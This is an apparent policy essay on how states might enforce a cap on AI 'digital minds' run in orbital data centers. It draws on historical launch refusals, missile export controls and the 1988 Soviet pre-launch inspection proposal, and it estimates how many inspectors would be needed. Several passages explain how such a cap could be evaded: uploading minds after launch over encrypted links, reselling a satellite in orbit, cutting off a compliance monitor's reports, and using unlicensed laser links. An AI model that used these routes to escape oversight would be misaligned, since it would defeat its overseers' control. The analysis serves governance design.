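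OTRAG, the West German company that tested rockets in Zaire and Libya, wanted to sell launches rather than buy them. Its founder, Lutz Kayser, planned to bundle mass-produced rocket tubes, each 16 meters long and 27 centimeters wide, into launchers that could carry satellites of ten tons or more. He expected to charge a tenth of the usual price. Governments could stop him by denying him a launch site, so they did not have to refuse the satellites themselves.

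President Mobutu of Zaire leased OTRAG a plateau as big as East Germany, according to a press report translated in JPRS's *Near East/North Africa Report*. The first test flight took place in May 1977. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025) recounts that the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany all feared the technology would reach hostile states. A 1978 press release from Penthouse magazine reported that the Soviet ambassador had formally protested to Zaire, but it also made allegations about secret missiles that remain unproven. The US Secretary of State asked for an intelligence assessment of the company on a Saturday and received it by the following Tuesday, according to the cover note to the CIA's *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG* (1978).

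According to the report that JPRS translated, West Germany then promised Mobutu more development aid if he expelled OTRAG. He ended the agreement in 1979. Libyan officials had visited Kayser in Zaire shortly before, and OTRAG, almost out of money, built a special rocket for them and moved its tests to Libya. American and Western European intelligence reports soon revealed that Libyan military officials were running much of the operation. In December 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *German rocketmaker halts operations in Libya* reported that the company had stopped work there. OTRAG officials denied that the program had been a cover for selling weapons. OTRAG made its last test flight from Sweden in 1983 and never reached orbit.

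OTRAG might have failed even in a friendly country. It had flown bundles of no more than four tubes and would have needed dozens to put a satellite in orbit. *The dictator's rocketeer*, however, blames foreign pressure for the failure at least as much as any technical shortcomings.

Still, three things made this refusal unusually easy to enforce. Rocket tests are loud and need a lot of empty land, so OTRAG could not hide them. Its first host needed aid, and West Germany could afford to provide it. Most importantly, the two superpowers wanted the same outcome, so Kayser could not turn to one for support against the other. A coalition enforcing a cap could treat a small country that offered a launch site much as West Germany treated Zaire, provided no major power backed that country.

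### OneWeb's seven months without a rocket

OneWeb, a satellite internet company based in London, had 428 satellites in orbit when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Another 36 were days from launch on a Soyuz rocket at Baikonur, the site that Russia rents in Kazakhstan. On March 2 the Russian space agency demanded a guarantee that nobody would use the satellites for military purposes. It also told the British government to sell its stake in the company. Britain refused, and on March 3 OneWeb suspended all its launches from Baikonur.

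OneWeb announced a contract with SpaceX on March 21 and one with NewSpace India, the Indian space agency's commercial arm, on April 20. An Indian rocket launched the first 36 replacement satellites on October 22, and a Falcon 9 launched 40 more on December 8. Russia's refusal had stopped deployment for about seven and a half months. By the end of March 2023, OneWeb had enough satellites in orbit for worldwide coverage.

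OneWeb could pay for replacement launches, but it was also lucky in its connections. Its largest shareholder was the Indian conglomerate Bharti, and India wanted to prove that its heaviest rocket could win foreign customers. SpaceX also agreed to launch OneWeb's satellites, even though its Starlink service competes with OneWeb.

KOMPSAT-6, a South Korean radar satellite, waited much longer. It lost its place on a Russian rocket in the same year and moved to Europe's small Vega C. It was still on the ground at the start of 2026, partly because the satellite due to share the rocket was late. South Korea had the money and friendly governments to turn to, but it had chosen a rocket that seldom flew.

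Russia never launched or returned the 36 satellites, and OneWeb wrote off about $229 million for them and the suspended launches. OneWeb could replace them because its factory in Florida made many identical satellites. An owner with only one satellite would have had to start again. A launching state can keep a satellite as well as refuse to launch it, since it usually has the hardware by the time it refuses. Someone trying to smuggle a computer past a cap would fear confiscation more than a rejected application, but a government that confiscated hardware for political ends, as Russia did, would soon lose honest customers too.

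### Iran's Russian launches and North Korea's own rocket

American sanctions keep Iranian satellites off American rockets, but Russia has launched them for two decades. It put Iran's first satellite, Sina-1, into orbit in October 2005. The imaging satellite Khayyam followed in August 2022, when Russia was seeking Iranian drones for its war in Ukraine. Russia launched more Iranian satellites in February and November 2024 and in July and December 2025. The last launch came three months after United Nations sanctions on Iran had come back into force. Britain, France and Germany had triggered the sanctions' return, but Russia did not recognize it as valid.

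Iran has also launched satellites on its own rockets since 2009. In September 2024 an Iranian rocket launched Chamran-1, which weighed about 60 kilograms, as much as Starcloud-1, the satellite that took an H100 to orbit. Despite being under some of the world's heaviest sanctions, Iran could therefore already launch an H100 on a satellite of that weight, if it obtained the chip and could power and cool it.

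North Korea had no foreign launch company to turn to. The United Nations Security Council ordered it to suspend its ballistic missile program in 2006, and in 2009 banned it from any launch using ballistic missile technology, a ban that covers its satellite rockets. North Korea still reached orbit in December 2012. Its third attempt to launch a spy satellite, Malligyong-1, succeeded on November 21, 2023, less than six months after the first.

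South Korea had recovered parts of the satellite lost in the first attempt and judged it useless for military reconnaissance. Isolation seems to have made North Korea's satellites worse without preventing their launch. Lower quality would also matter for a cap, because a computer that overheats or often loses power can't host a mind for long.

### What decides the length of the delay

| Case | Who refused, and why | What happened next | Delay |
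|---|---|---|---|
| Symphonie, 1968 | The United States, except for experimental use, to protect Intelsat | Its owners waited for a European rocket, then accepted the terms | Over 4 years, partly because Europa II failed; 11 years until Ariane flew |
| OTRAG, 1979 | Zaire, under foreign pressure, over fears about missiles | It moved to Libya and stopped work there in 1981 | Permanent |
| OneWeb, 2022 | Russia, unless Britain sold its stake and OneWeb ruled out military use | It hired SpaceX and NewSpace India | 7.5 months, and the loss of 36 satellites |
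| Iranian satellites, since 2005 | The United States, through sanctions | Russia launched some, and Iran launched others itself | Little, when Russia was willing |
| North Korean satellites, since 2006 | The Security Council, over missiles | North Korea built its own rocket | 6 years to the first satellite; 17 to Malligyong-1 |

The interests of other states explain these differences best. OneWeb and Iran both found a government that gained something from helping them. OTRAG found one in Libya, but Libya had no rocket of its own and wanted a weapon more than a launch business. Money shortens the wait only when somebody is willing to sell. Without a seller, the ability to build a rocket matters most. Building one took Europe and North Korea years, even though both had worked on rockets before.

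Harbor-1, the imaginary satellite full of unlicensed minds, would probably follow OneWeb's path. If the FAA refused the launch, the company could ship the satellite to a country outside the cap and might launch it within a year, unless export controls stopped the shipment. The launch fee alone might not persuade a foreign government to annoy the United States, but a government that wanted digital workers or soldiers for itself might launch the satellite for free, just as Russia had reasons besides the fee to help Iran.

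If every state with a rocket refused to launch the hardware, the company would have to build its own rocket, and its position would be closer to OTRAG's. It would need a host country, a great deal of money and perhaps a decade of tests that other governments could watch. A refusal by all launching states would therefore be far stronger than a refusal by all but one.

### How missile controls slow the spread of rockets

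The number of states that must agree depends partly on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among 35 governments to limit exports of rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Seven Western governments announced it in 1987. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* describes it as a direct response to the kind of risk OTRAG had posed.

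The strictest rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) cover rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, along with their stages and large engines. Almost any rocket able to launch a useful satellite meets that threshold, because space launchers and long-range missiles need much the same technology. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting these items and promise not to export the factories that make them. They consider less sensitive parts case by case. The MTCR is not a treaty, so each government makes its own decisions and no court can overrule it.

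India's experience shows how long such controls can delay a country. In 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, and the knowledge to make them. The United States imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992, and Russia then supplied some engines but withheld the knowledge. India first reached orbit with its own engine of this kind in January 2014, though it might have needed many of those years even with Russian help, since such engines are hard to build. In 2022 a larger Indian hydrogen engine helped carry OneWeb's satellites to orbit after Russia had refused to launch them.

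The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) limits the sale of rockets but not of launches. When Russia launches an Iranian satellite, Russia keeps control of the rocket and Iran learns little about it. The regime would therefore not stop a member from launching a foreign customer's computing hardware for hosting minds. It also doesn't bind Iran, North Korea or China, which aren't members, though China says it applies similar rules.

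The United States loosened its policy on the MTCR in 2025. In January, President Biden told officials to consider some exports in the strictest category, including space launch technology, case by case if the buyer was a trusted partner with good export controls. In September, the Trump administration made large drones easier to sell by treating them like crewed aircraft, but that change has little to do with orbital launch.

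The January change could help more American allies build rockets, and each new launching state would be another government that had to join a cap. But a country that relied on American engines or guidance systems would need American permission to keep buying them, and the United States could make that permission depend on refusing to launch unlicensed computers. It would have no such leverage over North Korea, which built its rocket without American help.

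### The rockets that may compete with Starship by 2030

Forethought estimates that Starship could launch payloads for about $93 a kilogram if SpaceX flew each booster and upper stage ten times, compared with roughly $1,500 today. In its slower scenario, 1,095 Starship launches in 2031 put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit, or 1 gigawatt for every 274 launches. Forethought assumes that a reusable Starship carries 150 tonnes, so a gigawatt of computing would weigh about 41,000 tonnes. If each Starship carried only 100 tonnes, it would weigh about 27,000 tonnes.

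The table uses the higher weight. The Starship price is Forethought's estimate of SpaceX's own cost, and customers would probably pay more. The other figures are rough and based on reported launch prices.

| Rocket | Status or expected date | Tonnes to low orbit | Dollars per kilogram | Launches to lift a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship (United States) | Cheap, frequent flights expected between 2027 and 2030 | 150 | 93 | 270 |
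| Long March 9 (China) | 2030 to 2033 | 150 | Unknown | 270 |
| Long March 10 (China) | In time for a Moon landing planned by 2030 | 70 | Unknown | 590 |
| New Glenn (United States) | Flying since 2025 | 45 | 2,400 | 910 |
| Ariane 6 (Europe) | Flying since 2024 | 22 | 6,000 | 1,900 |
| Neutron (United States) | First flight planned for late 2026 or after | 13 | 4,200 | 3,200 |

Forethought considers Starship's nearest competitors to be three to five years behind. Blue Origin has announced a larger New Glenn that would lift more than 70 tonnes and might fly in 2027. But the company stopped work on a reusable upper stage in 2025, and Forethought sees no way for New Glenn to approach Starship's costs without one. Chinese companies are testing smaller reusable rockets. One, Zhuque-3, reached orbit in December 2025, but its booster crashed on the way back.

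Europe is again spending heavily to avoid depending on American companies. The Space Review describes Europe's planned IRIS² communications constellation as an attempt to avoid relying on SpaceX. Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, expects to reach ten Ariane 6 flights a year by 2029, and at that rate launching a gigawatt of computing hardware would take 190 years.

The European Space Agency's director general told AFP that the agency has decided its next generation of rockets will be very different (Space Daily). The agency also plans to buy launches from private companies instead of developing the rockets itself. Those companies have far less money than SpaceX, which investors valued at several hundred times as much as its European counterparts, according to a 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center.

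Political friction may strengthen Europe's resolve, as it did in the 1970s. In September 2026, SpaceX, Blue Origin and Starcloud were among the companies that withdrew from a space summit in Paris after the White House intervened, according to SatNews' *U.S. Commercial Launch and Satellite Operators Withdraw from European Space Summit* (2026).

Rivals inside the United States, which need licenses from the same government, could instead make a cap easier to enforce. If NASA and the Pentagon had another company to rely on, a threat to suspend SpaceX's licenses would be more believable.

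The US government could do more to help SpaceX's competitors. Guenther (2025) reports in *Reigniting Rocket Competition* that SpaceX made 95 percent of American launches in 2024 and holds five launch pads, while its main competitors have two each. Other launch companies told her that FAA staff had set their license applications aside to deal with SpaceX's. She recommends that NASA limit the share of its launches that any one company can win, or guarantee a minimum share to at least two companies.

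### Stopping one satellite and stopping a gigawatt

Nearly every orbital rocket in the world can carry a 60-kilogram satellite like Starcloud-1. To keep one on the ground, every launching state would have to refuse it, and new small rockets will make such a complete refusal harder to achieve. Spectrum, a small rocket from the German company Isar Aerospace, is designed to carry about a tonne, enough for sixteen such satellites.

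No country can yet launch a gigawatt of computing in a year. Everything the world sent to orbit in 2025 weighed about 3,200 tonnes. If all of that had been computing satellites of the kind Forethought assumes, it would have supplied about 78 megawatts. China's 338 tons would have supplied about 8 megawatts, enough for 5,900 H100s. That is 5,900 minds by the speed count, or fewer than five by the memory count.

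Cost is an obstacle too. Forethought puts the computing hardware for a gigawatt at $25.6 billion. Launching it on New Glenn at today's price would add almost $100 billion, while launching it on Starship at its estimated cost would add less than $4 billion. Someone planning a large population of digital minds would therefore want Starship, and the FAA licenses every commercial Starship launch. Blue Origin, the only other company outside China likely to offer comparable capacity this decade, also needs FAA licenses.

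The United States could thus hold back gigawatts of orbital computing for some years without another country's consent, if Congress gave officials the legal grounds. It would lose this ability once China could fly Long March 9 often and cheaply, probably several years after the rocket's first flight. A government that wanted China to agree to a limit would do better to negotiate before then, while China still had little orbital computing to give up.

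## The Soviet plan of 1988 to inspect every payload before launch

The United States could hold back large orbital data centers for some years on its own, but a limit that also covered Chinese rockets would need an agreement that each side could check. The Soviet Union once proposed such a check for weapons. On March 17, 1987, its delegate Yuri Nazarkin asked the Conference on Disarmament, a 40-nation negotiating forum in Geneva, to create an international body to inspect every object before its launch into space. He gave no details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Propose International Panel for On-Site Inspections of All Space Launches*. Exactly a year later, he submitted a memorandum with many of the missing details.

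The 1988 plan was unusual for the Soviet government, according to *Verification* (1990), by the Soviet diplomats Kokeyev and Androsov. For decades the government had distrusted inspections on its soil as a cover for spying. Its draft treaties of 1981 and 1983 against weapons in space relied mainly on consultations and on what each country could observe with its own equipment. That attitude changed after 1985, under Mikhail Gorbachev.

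### What the inspectors would have done

The memorandum, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Establishment of an International System of Verification of the Non-Deployment of Weapons* (1988), calls inspection directly before launch "the simplest and most effective method" of making sure an object is not a weapon. It proposes an International Space Inspectorate under a council of all the member states, with the states sharing the cost.

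Before each launch, a state would declare the place, date and time, the type of rocket, the planned orbit and general data about the payload. Permanent teams of inspectors would live near the launch sites and check every payload, starting some days before workers mounted it on the rocket. They could also visit agreed factories, storage depots, laboratories and test centers.

The host state would keep a good deal of influence over inspections. It would have to agree to the inspectors' appointment and approve any instruments they brought, and it would set the time, place and planned length of their access to the satellite. The memorandum leaves open whether inspectors could look inside the satellite. It also leaves blank the number of inspectors and the days of notice, because the Soviet Union wanted to settle these in negotiations.

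If a state suspected another of an undeclared launch, it could ask the inspectorate to demand an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could request a special inspection of the launch site and of the area where parts of the rocket and spacecraft had landed. The accused state would have to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors without delay, and the accuser could send two observers. But the payload would already be in orbit, so the inspectors could examine little besides the launch pad and fallen rocket stages. For emergencies, Kokeyev and Androsov mention a Canadian concept called PAXSAT, in which a satellite would examine the suspicious one from a parallel orbit.

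The memorandum sets no penalty for violations and doesn't give inspectors the power to stop a launch. In the 1950s the Soviet Union wanted to leave punishment for breaking disarmament agreements to the UN Security Council. Each of the council's five permanent members can veto action against itself, and by 1988 all five had put satellites into orbit on their own rockets.

### Objections to the plan

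The United States replied that existing treaties already limited military activities in space, making an inspectorate unnecessary. Doyle (1998), in *Confidence Building Measures Using Space Resources*, calls this view untenable because those treaties don't cover all weapons and not every country has joined them. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit.

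American officials also had reason to suspect the Soviet Union's motive. Western delegates thought the proposal was mostly an attempt to block the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's research program for a missile defense based partly in space. The United States said the Soviets had been researching space weapons for years, which they denied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

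Secret military payloads were a more serious obstacle. An inspector from a rival country who saw a spy satellite's mirror could estimate how much detail its camera could make out. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Prevention of an Arms Race* (1990) records that some delegations considered most space activities military and many of them vital to deterrence. One unnamed delegation cited the disclosure of information as a reason to oppose a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and the same worry would apply to inspecting every payload. The Soviet Union had shared this worry in 1955, when it rejected President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal because aerial photographs could help the United States aim its nuclear weapons.

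Inspectors would also have needed to know what counted as a weapon. The memorandum covers devices built or re-equipped to strike objects in space, in the atmosphere or on the ground, but leaves the list of such devices to later talks. *Prevention of an Arms Race in Outer Space*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), compares two other definitions. East Germany suggested in 1989 defining an anti-satellite weapon as something "specifically designed and intended" to damage or interfere with space objects. An earlier study by the institute included anything with the inherent capability to do so.

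The East German definition would miss a weapon if its owner could pass it off as a repair satellite. *The History of PAROS* (Reitmann, 2025) points out that the institute's definition would cover a satellite that removes debris, since its robotic arm could also break a working satellite. (PAROS is diplomats' shorthand for preventing an arms race in outer space.) The institute's definition would arguably cover any satellite that can steer into another.

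Many weapons against satellites never pass through a space launch site as payloads. The memorandum exempted ballistic missiles that put nothing into orbit, although they can destroy satellites. In 2021 Russia hit one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile and created more than 1,500 pieces of debris. The next year, a Russian cyberattack on a satellite network interrupted control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. American missile defense plans also shifted to ground-based weapons for a time. In a speech published by International Information Programs (2000), the US ambassador to the conference said the weapons then under consideration were "terrestrial, not space-based".

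### Why the plan lapsed

The plan never reached formal negotiations. Kokeyev and Androsov blame the United States, which refused multilateral talks on space weapons. The conference's committee on space could only discuss the subject. The UN General Assembly's *Prevention of an arms race in outer space* (1988) asked for a committee that could work toward negotiations, but in 1990 the existing committee's task was still to "examine" and "identify" issues. That year one delegation mentioned an inspectorate as the last of four measures to make space activities more open. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the committee ended after 1994 because the conference could no longer agree on a program of work.

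Later treaty drafts did not revive inspection before launch. In 2008, Russia and China proposed a ban on weapons in space. Both that draft and its 2014 revision left verification to a possible additional protocol, and the United States objected to the delay. In 1988, it had turned down the Soviet inspection proposal, which was meant to make a space arms control agreement verifiable. The United States (2008) dismissed such agreements as "unnecessary and unverifiable" in a statement on a related UN resolution.

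Some recent proposals avoid the need to inspect payloads by restricting what states do instead of what they launch. Samson, in *Shifting Out of Neutral*, argues for a treaty against anti-satellite tests that create debris. Other countries can detect such tests without inspections. A cap on digital minds could not be verified this way, because running a mind leaves no debris.

Inspecting payloads for weapons has become politically harder since 1988. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) notes that a 2025 American executive order calls for interceptors in space as part of a new missile defense. Inspectors looking for weapons would now find some that a government had openly decided to build. A separate inspectorate for computers might have a better chance of being accepted, since it could ignore the interceptors.

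### Inspecting computers instead of weapons

The permanent inspection teams would transfer to computing hardware better than the rest of the Soviet plan. Kokeyev and Androsov argue that launch sites are few and impossible to conceal, which is still broadly true. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a large rocket within moments, so a country could not secretly build up a large population of digital minds in orbit from a hidden site.

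The declarations would need much more detail. "General data" about a payload might be enough to distinguish a weather satellite from an interceptor, but an inspector of hardware that can host minds would need the same parts list and power budget that a New Zealand official would need to enforce a cap. The inspector could then calculate the maximum number of instances the hardware could run.

That calculation would not show what the computers were going to run. A processor has many lawful uses, and its owner could still load a mind after launch. A mind loaded this way would escape inspection just as a ground-based missile would have under the Soviet plan, because neither passes through the launch site. Inspectors could confirm that a satellite was *able* to run 50 minds, but somebody else would have to find out whether it did.

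Defining the object of inspection would be easier, however, because a cap allows some digital minds, whereas the Soviet plan allowed no weapons. Officials enforcing the Soviet plan would have had to classify every satellite as permitted or forbidden, and a broad definition would have forbidden useful ones. Under a cap, officials could define mind-hosting compute broadly, count all of it toward a national quota and still allow its launch. A country that used its quota for weather forecasts would complain that the count was unfair, but it would keep its satellites.

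Secret payloads would remain a problem, since spy satellites may carry powerful processors to analyze their own images. Exempting them would leave the same gap as the American exemption for government payloads. A partial inspection might be acceptable to both sides. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, provides a precedent. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Seventy-First Plenary Meeting* (1988) contains a Soviet negotiator's account of the continuous monitoring the treaty allowed at the exits of a missile factory in Votkinsk. American inspectors there later used an X-ray scanner to check containers leaving the plant for banned missiles without opening each one.

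A scanner for satellites would have to detect racks of processors without revealing much about any camera on board. Nobody seems to have built one that rival governments would trust. But the Votkinsk arrangement shows that two hostile powers could accept each other's inspectors outside sensitive factories when both wanted the treaty.

The procedure for undeclared launches would be the weakest part. Inspectors could estimate the payload's maximum mass from the size of the rocket, and from that the most computing it could have carried. To discourage such launches, a treaty would need an automatic penalty, such as counting a full load of processors against the launching state's quota unless the state proved the payload held fewer. This would at least give an honest state a reason to declare its launches.

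### How many inspectors it would take

Roughly 120 rockets tried to reach orbit in 1988, about three quarters of them Soviet, and most carried a single satellite. Nearly three times as many now try each year, and the number of satellites has grown much faster.

Even so, the inspections would require a fairly small staff. At two person-days per satellite, inspecting the 4,544 spacecraft launched in 2025 would have taken about 9,100 person-days, or a year's work for about 41 people. Permanent teams would need more staff, because they would spend much of their time waiting. Placing 20 inspectors at each of 25 launch sites would require 500 people.

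A rideshare such as Transporter-18 would take the most work to inspect, at 260 person-days, because its satellites differ and inspectors would learn almost nothing about one by checking another.

A Starship full of identical satellites would be quicker to inspect, because inspectors could open a random sample. Suppose it carries 50 two-tonne satellites, each with 50 declared chips, for a total close to Forethought's estimate of the computing power one launch could carry. Suppose also that the company has secretly doubled the number of chips in some of them.

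| Altered satellites, out of 50 | Undeclared chips | Satellites to open for a 95% chance of finding an altered one | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 96 |
| 5 | 250 | 22 | 44 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 5 | 10 |

Inspectors can therefore detect large-scale cheating by checking only a few satellites per flight. A sample of five would usually miss a single altered satellite, but if a company included one on every flight, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of catching it by the 29th. By then, up to 1,400 undeclared chips could be in orbit, equivalent to 1,400 minds by the speed count or one by the memory count.

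Sampling would matter more as launches increased. If the United States reached its target of 10,000 launches a year and all of them were Starships like this one, opening five satellites per flight would occupy about 450 inspectors, and opening every satellite would occupy about 4,500. *Space governance*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests that launches could eventually reach hundreds a day, which would multiply both figures by about ten.

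### Multilateral limits during rapid AI progress

The Soviet memorandum proposed setting up the inspectorate without waiting for a treaty against space weapons. Some recent proposals for governing space would also have countries agree on a mechanism before anyone needs it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests requiring multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses resources in space. It also mentions limiting the number of objects sent into orbit. Such rules might take effect only if AI began to improve itself very rapidly, or once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. The essay says these ideas need more research and that some may turn out to be harmful.

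Forethought mainly worries that one country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize resources in the solar system and then outgrow everyone else. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. An approval rule might cover orbital data centers if "using resources" included collecting sunlight, but treaty drafters would need to state that explicitly. A limit on the number of objects would be easy to check, but it would be a poor way to restrict the minds running in orbit, because one large satellite can hold more processors than hundreds of small ones.

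A trigger would suit a population cap well. Countries could accept inspectors now, while there are few computers in orbit, and agree that quotas would begin once those computers' combined power passed a threshold such as one gigawatt. 80,000 Hours thinks that arms control may be easier before anyone has built the weapon. But it warns that delaying risky activities in space can require more international agreement than is feasible, because companies want the profits and governments fear falling behind a rival.

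Forethought is somewhat more hopeful about such rivalries if each side can see what the other does and respond. It imagines the United States limiting the power plants it builds each year, and China then doing the same. Yearly limits on orbital computing could work similarly, since a country that launched too much one year would face a larger rival fleet the next. Countries could also start without a treaty. *A Results Oriented and Form Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2026), from VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna, notes that few if any proposals for space security have become national rules. It recommends more work on national rules, and a treaty to adopt the ones that prove effective. The United States could inspect computers at its own launch sites first and offer China access in return for the same.

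A common objection to such limits is that they entrench whoever is ahead. The Soviet Union raised this objection in 1946 to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It saw the plan as a way to preserve American superiority while the United States still had its bombs. India or Brazil could object in the same way to a cap imposed after SpaceX had filled the best orbits with computers. If the rules restricted only new launches, the United States would keep its fleet and latecomers would get whatever remained, which would be unfair even if every country faced the same inspections.

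One reply is that the leader would gain even more without limits. If Forethought is right about how quickly a lead in space could grow, a country in second place should want a ceiling more than the country in first. This argument holds only if the ceiling applies to satellites already in orbit and reserves part of the total for countries that have not launched any.

Forethought also proposes that such commitments expire unless states renew them. Its example is Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. Because these were temporary, other countries were more willing to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. However, a temporary rule can still protect the leader while it lasts. The United States dominated Intelsat during the interim years, and NASA refused in that period to launch Symphonie for commercial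 use.

A temporary cap of 20 calendar years would feel like 20,000 years to a digital mind that it limited, if that mind ran a thousand times faster than a human one. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which would bring the review sooner as the number or speed of the minds increased. Inspectors' counts of the chips in orbit would then help determine when the law expires, as well as help enforce the limit.

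## What control remains after hardware reaches orbit

Inspectors at a launch site could count the processors in a satellite, but they could not inspect it again after launch. A government with a cap on digital minds would then have to rely on its power over people and equipment on the ground, or wait for the hardware to wear out.

### Loading minds after launch

A company can have an honest reason to launch a computer with no AI model on it. Forethought suggests sending AI satellites up "empty" and then training a model in orbit or uploading one by encrypted link, because a spy might otherwise copy the model at the factory or the launch site. Following this advice would also defeat any search for minds before launch, since an inspector could read every drive on board and find none, even though the owner hadn't lied.

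Uploading a mind to the satellite would be quick. Forethought puts today's commercial laser links between satellites at 1 to 100 gigabits a second. A mind that fits in one terabyte would take a little over two hours at the slowest of these speeds and 80 seconds at the fastest. The 100-terabyte brain emulation from the Starmind estimates would take about nine days at the slowest and about two hours at the fastest. The owner would need to send only one mind, since the satellite could copy it onto every chip with enough room. Someone monitoring the link might learn how much data was sent, but encryption would hide whether it was a mind or a weather model.

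A mind trained in orbit would leave even less trace, because no copy of it would have existed on Earth. Forethought thinks large training runs will be difficult there because the links between satellites are far slower than the cables inside a data center, so uploading a mind trained on Earth is more likely for now.

Operators also routinely update their satellites' software. A satellite could pass a remote inspection and receive a thousand digital minds the next day, so a single check after launch would be little more useful than a check before it.

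### A satellite sold to Iran in orbit

A satellite in orbit can also change owners quietly. On June 6, 2024, a Chinese Ceres-1 rocket launched TEE-01B, an imaging satellite, from Jiuquan. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, reports that Chang Guang Satellite Technology built it for Earth Eye, an export broker in Beijing. Official Chinese announcements said it was for land surveys, disaster monitoring and mapping. According to leaked Iranian military documents that the Financial Times reported on in April 2026, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had acquired the satellite by the end of 2024 and used it to watch American bases before and after missile and drone strikes. The Chinese government calls accusations of this kind "fabricated rumors".

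Earth Eye sells satellites by "on-orbit delivery", transferring each one to the buyer after confirming that its systems work, according to China in Space's *Iran Allegedly Using Chinese Satellite Images, Surprising U.S. Space Force*. Army Recognition notes that the seller therefore did not have to physically export sensitive hardware. TEE-01B weighs 112 kilograms, nearly twice as much as Starcloud-1, so a broker could deliver an AI chip the same way.

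China probably kept jurisdiction after the sale, because only a launching state can be the state of registry. China qualifies because the launch took place on its territory. Iran would qualify only if it had procured the launch, and buying a satellite already in orbit does not clearly count as procuring its launch. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended that states report a change in supervision of a satellite in orbit, but such a report is voluntary and would not make the buyer's country a launching state.

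China also seems to have kept the means to cut the satellite off. The documents describe control through ground stations belonging to Emposat, another Beijing company. The Maritime Executive explains that Iran could use a Chinese control station remotely, "in effect from a laptop", and so needed no station of its own that an enemy could bomb. Emposat denies knowing of any Iranian military use, according to China in Space's *Emposat Denies Knowledge of Iran Using Chinese Satellite via Its Ground Stations*. If the documents are accurate, Iran chose what the satellite photographed, but the Chinese government could have ended the arrangement by ordering Emposat to cut off access.

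The United States had neither jurisdiction nor a ground station to close, so it imposed sanctions. Kharon reports that the Treasury designated Earth Eye and Chang Guang in May 2026. Chang Guang had been under American sanctions since 2023 for supplying images to Russian forces. It abandoned a stock market listing in December 2024, citing the sanctions and its losses, then revived the plan and raised about $70 million from investors linked to the Chinese state. The sanctions clearly did the company some harm, but they gave Washington no way to command the satellite.

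The American owner of Harbor-1, the imaginary satellite full of unlicensed minds, could sell it to a company in a friendly country that has no cap. Export rules mostly allow this. The buyer could then move control to its own ground stations and change the encryption keys. The United States would be worse off, because it would remain the state of registry and stay liable for any damage, while everyone able to command the satellite would live abroad. The buyer's government would have practical control but no duty to enforce an American cap. Washington could prevent this by requiring its consent to any sale, provided it acted before the buyer took control.

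### The holds a state keeps

A state can still act against a satellite through five things that the satellite's owner may need.

| Hold | What the state can do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Radio license | Revoke it and fine an operator that keeps transmitting | The operator uses lasers or gets a license elsewhere, and a silent computer keeps computing |
| Ground stations | Disconnect or seize those on its territory | The operator rents stations abroad |
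| The operator's staff and assets | Prosecute managers, freeze accounts, refuse later licenses | The owner keeps no people or property in the country |
| Customers | Forbid them to buy the satellite's services | The owner sells elsewhere or wants no customers |
| Command of the satellite | Order the operator to delete the minds, cut the power or bring the satellite down | The operator refuses or lies, and nobody else has the keys |

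As Swarm's case suggested, these controls work well against a company based in the country but poorly against a foreign owner who needs only one satellite.

The American radio license is also becoming less demanding. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) adopted rules that speed up satellite applications, set fixed criteria for when an application serves the public interest, and eliminate many licensing and operating requirements. The rules also require operators to share data on their satellites' locations, which would help an enforcer find them.

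JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary by the lawyer and engineer Vishal Sharma, goes much further and says that orbital AI systems cannot easily be shut down, sanctioned or inspected. That is too pessimistic for operators whose staff a court can reach. Sharma is right that no regulator can board the satellite, and proposes building tamper-resistant monitoring software into the hardware to prove compliance continuously. Such a monitor might detect minds loaded after launch. But somebody would have to install it on the ground, and an owner willing to break the law could stop the satellite from sending the monitor's reports, in which case enforcers would know that something was wrong but be unable to stop it.

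As a last resort, a state could attack the satellite. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while replacing the satellite it destroys costs a few million. Every hit also creates debris. Hacking is cheaper, and the ground equipment is the weakest point. But either method could kill the minds on board. A government that adopted its cap to protect digital minds from miserable lives would struggle to justify destroying them unless it knew that copies existed somewhere safe.

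### Lasers between satellites, and the way back to the ground

Radio licensing does not cover laser links because the Radio Regulations, the treaty by which governments share out frequencies, define radio waves as those below 3,000 gigahertz. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2002) quotes this limit in a technical recommendation. A typical communications laser, with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometers, has a frequency of about 193,000 gigahertz. BAKOM, the Swiss communications regulator, explains that such lasers therefore need no license and their operators pay no spectrum fees.

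The 3,000-gigahertz limit makes sense because radio licensing exists to stop transmitters from interfering with each other. After 1,000 kilometers, a 29-gigahertz beam from a half-meter dish is roughly 20 kilometers wide, while a laser beam from a ten-centimeter telescope is about 15 meters wide and will almost never hit a receiver by accident. The laser beam is also hard to intercept or jam. ITU members agreed in 2002 that their conferences could regulate frequencies above the limit, and they discussed optical links in 2012, but no licensing system followed.

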